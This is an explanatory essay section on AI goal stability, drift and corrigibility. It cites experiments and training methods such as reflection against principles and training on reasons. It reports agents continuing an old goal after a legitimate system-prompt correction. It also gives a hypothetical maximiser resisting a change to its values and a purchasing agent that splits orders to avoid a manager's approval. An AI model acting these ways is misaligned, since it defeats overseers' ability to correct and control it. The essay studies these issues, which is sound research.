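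Some evidence supports this reply. In Menon and colleagues' takeover experiment, models that reasoned before acting resisted the inherited drift better than those that didn't. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and Haque (2026) had models evaluate, criticise and revise their answers against written principles. This required no further training and was particularly effective at reducing rare but serious violations.

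Leibo and colleagues describe a supporter of gun control who correctly calculates that some data count against the policy, then finds a sophisticated reason to dismiss the calculation. If a trained tendency steers an agent's reflection in the same way, more reasoning will give the agent better excuses for that tendency. The experiments provide little evidence about what an agent would conclude if it questioned its goal, because they had agents check their conduct against a goal or principles that someone else had supplied.

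### Training on reasons

Developers now try to give models reasons as well as rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, mostly explains why the model should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI said when it updated its Model Spec in October 2026 that it was exploring ways to teach models in training why its principles matter. A model that has learned the purpose of a rule may apply it better in cases that the people who wrote the rule didn't foresee, but it may also have more ways to argue that the rule doesn't apply.

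*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason about whichever principles it receives. Each training prompt comes with a randomly chosen set, so the model can't just memorise one, and the method carries over to principles the model hasn't seen before. This makes the model's reasoning more general, but it doesn't make its goals more stable, because if a model readily adopts any new set of principles, its goals depend on whoever writes them.

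*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model's stated principles and its behaviour to agree, and agreement also improved in categories left out of training. Training can produce this agreement by changing either the behaviour or the stated principles. If the purchasing agent claims never to split orders to avoid a manager's approval but sometimes does, it could become consistent by admitting that it does.

None of these studies tests whether learning the reasons for rules makes a goal more stable than learning the rules alone. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on rules and another on the same rules with reasons, then having each continue from the history of an agent that has drifted from its goal.

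### When stability is a fault

The goal-preservation argument applies equally to bad goals. A maximiser that values an on-time delivery at 100 would resist having that value changed to 200, even if the hospital had chosen 100 by mistake.

Menon and colleagues warn that agents resistant to drift may also lack corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct them. They argue that current agents' trouble sticking to a goal limits how long they could keep up a deception. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* points out that if an AI's values stay stable when it reflects on them, people won't be able to change them later, so the developers would have to get them right first. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly asks the model to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight for now, because current models may have flawed values.

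Goal stability can become a fault, as one experiment by Menon and colleagues shows. They had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude with reasoning usually switched too. An agent can therefore fail to follow a legitimate correction simply by continuing the pattern of its earlier actions, without aiming to protect its goal.

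The hospital wants its agent to keep its goal when a supplier's email argues for a different one, but to adopt a new goal when a manager edits the prompt. A drift score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the hospital would have to test both. It could have a supplier argue for higher prices over many orders, then have a manager change the goal and check whether the next orders follow the new one.
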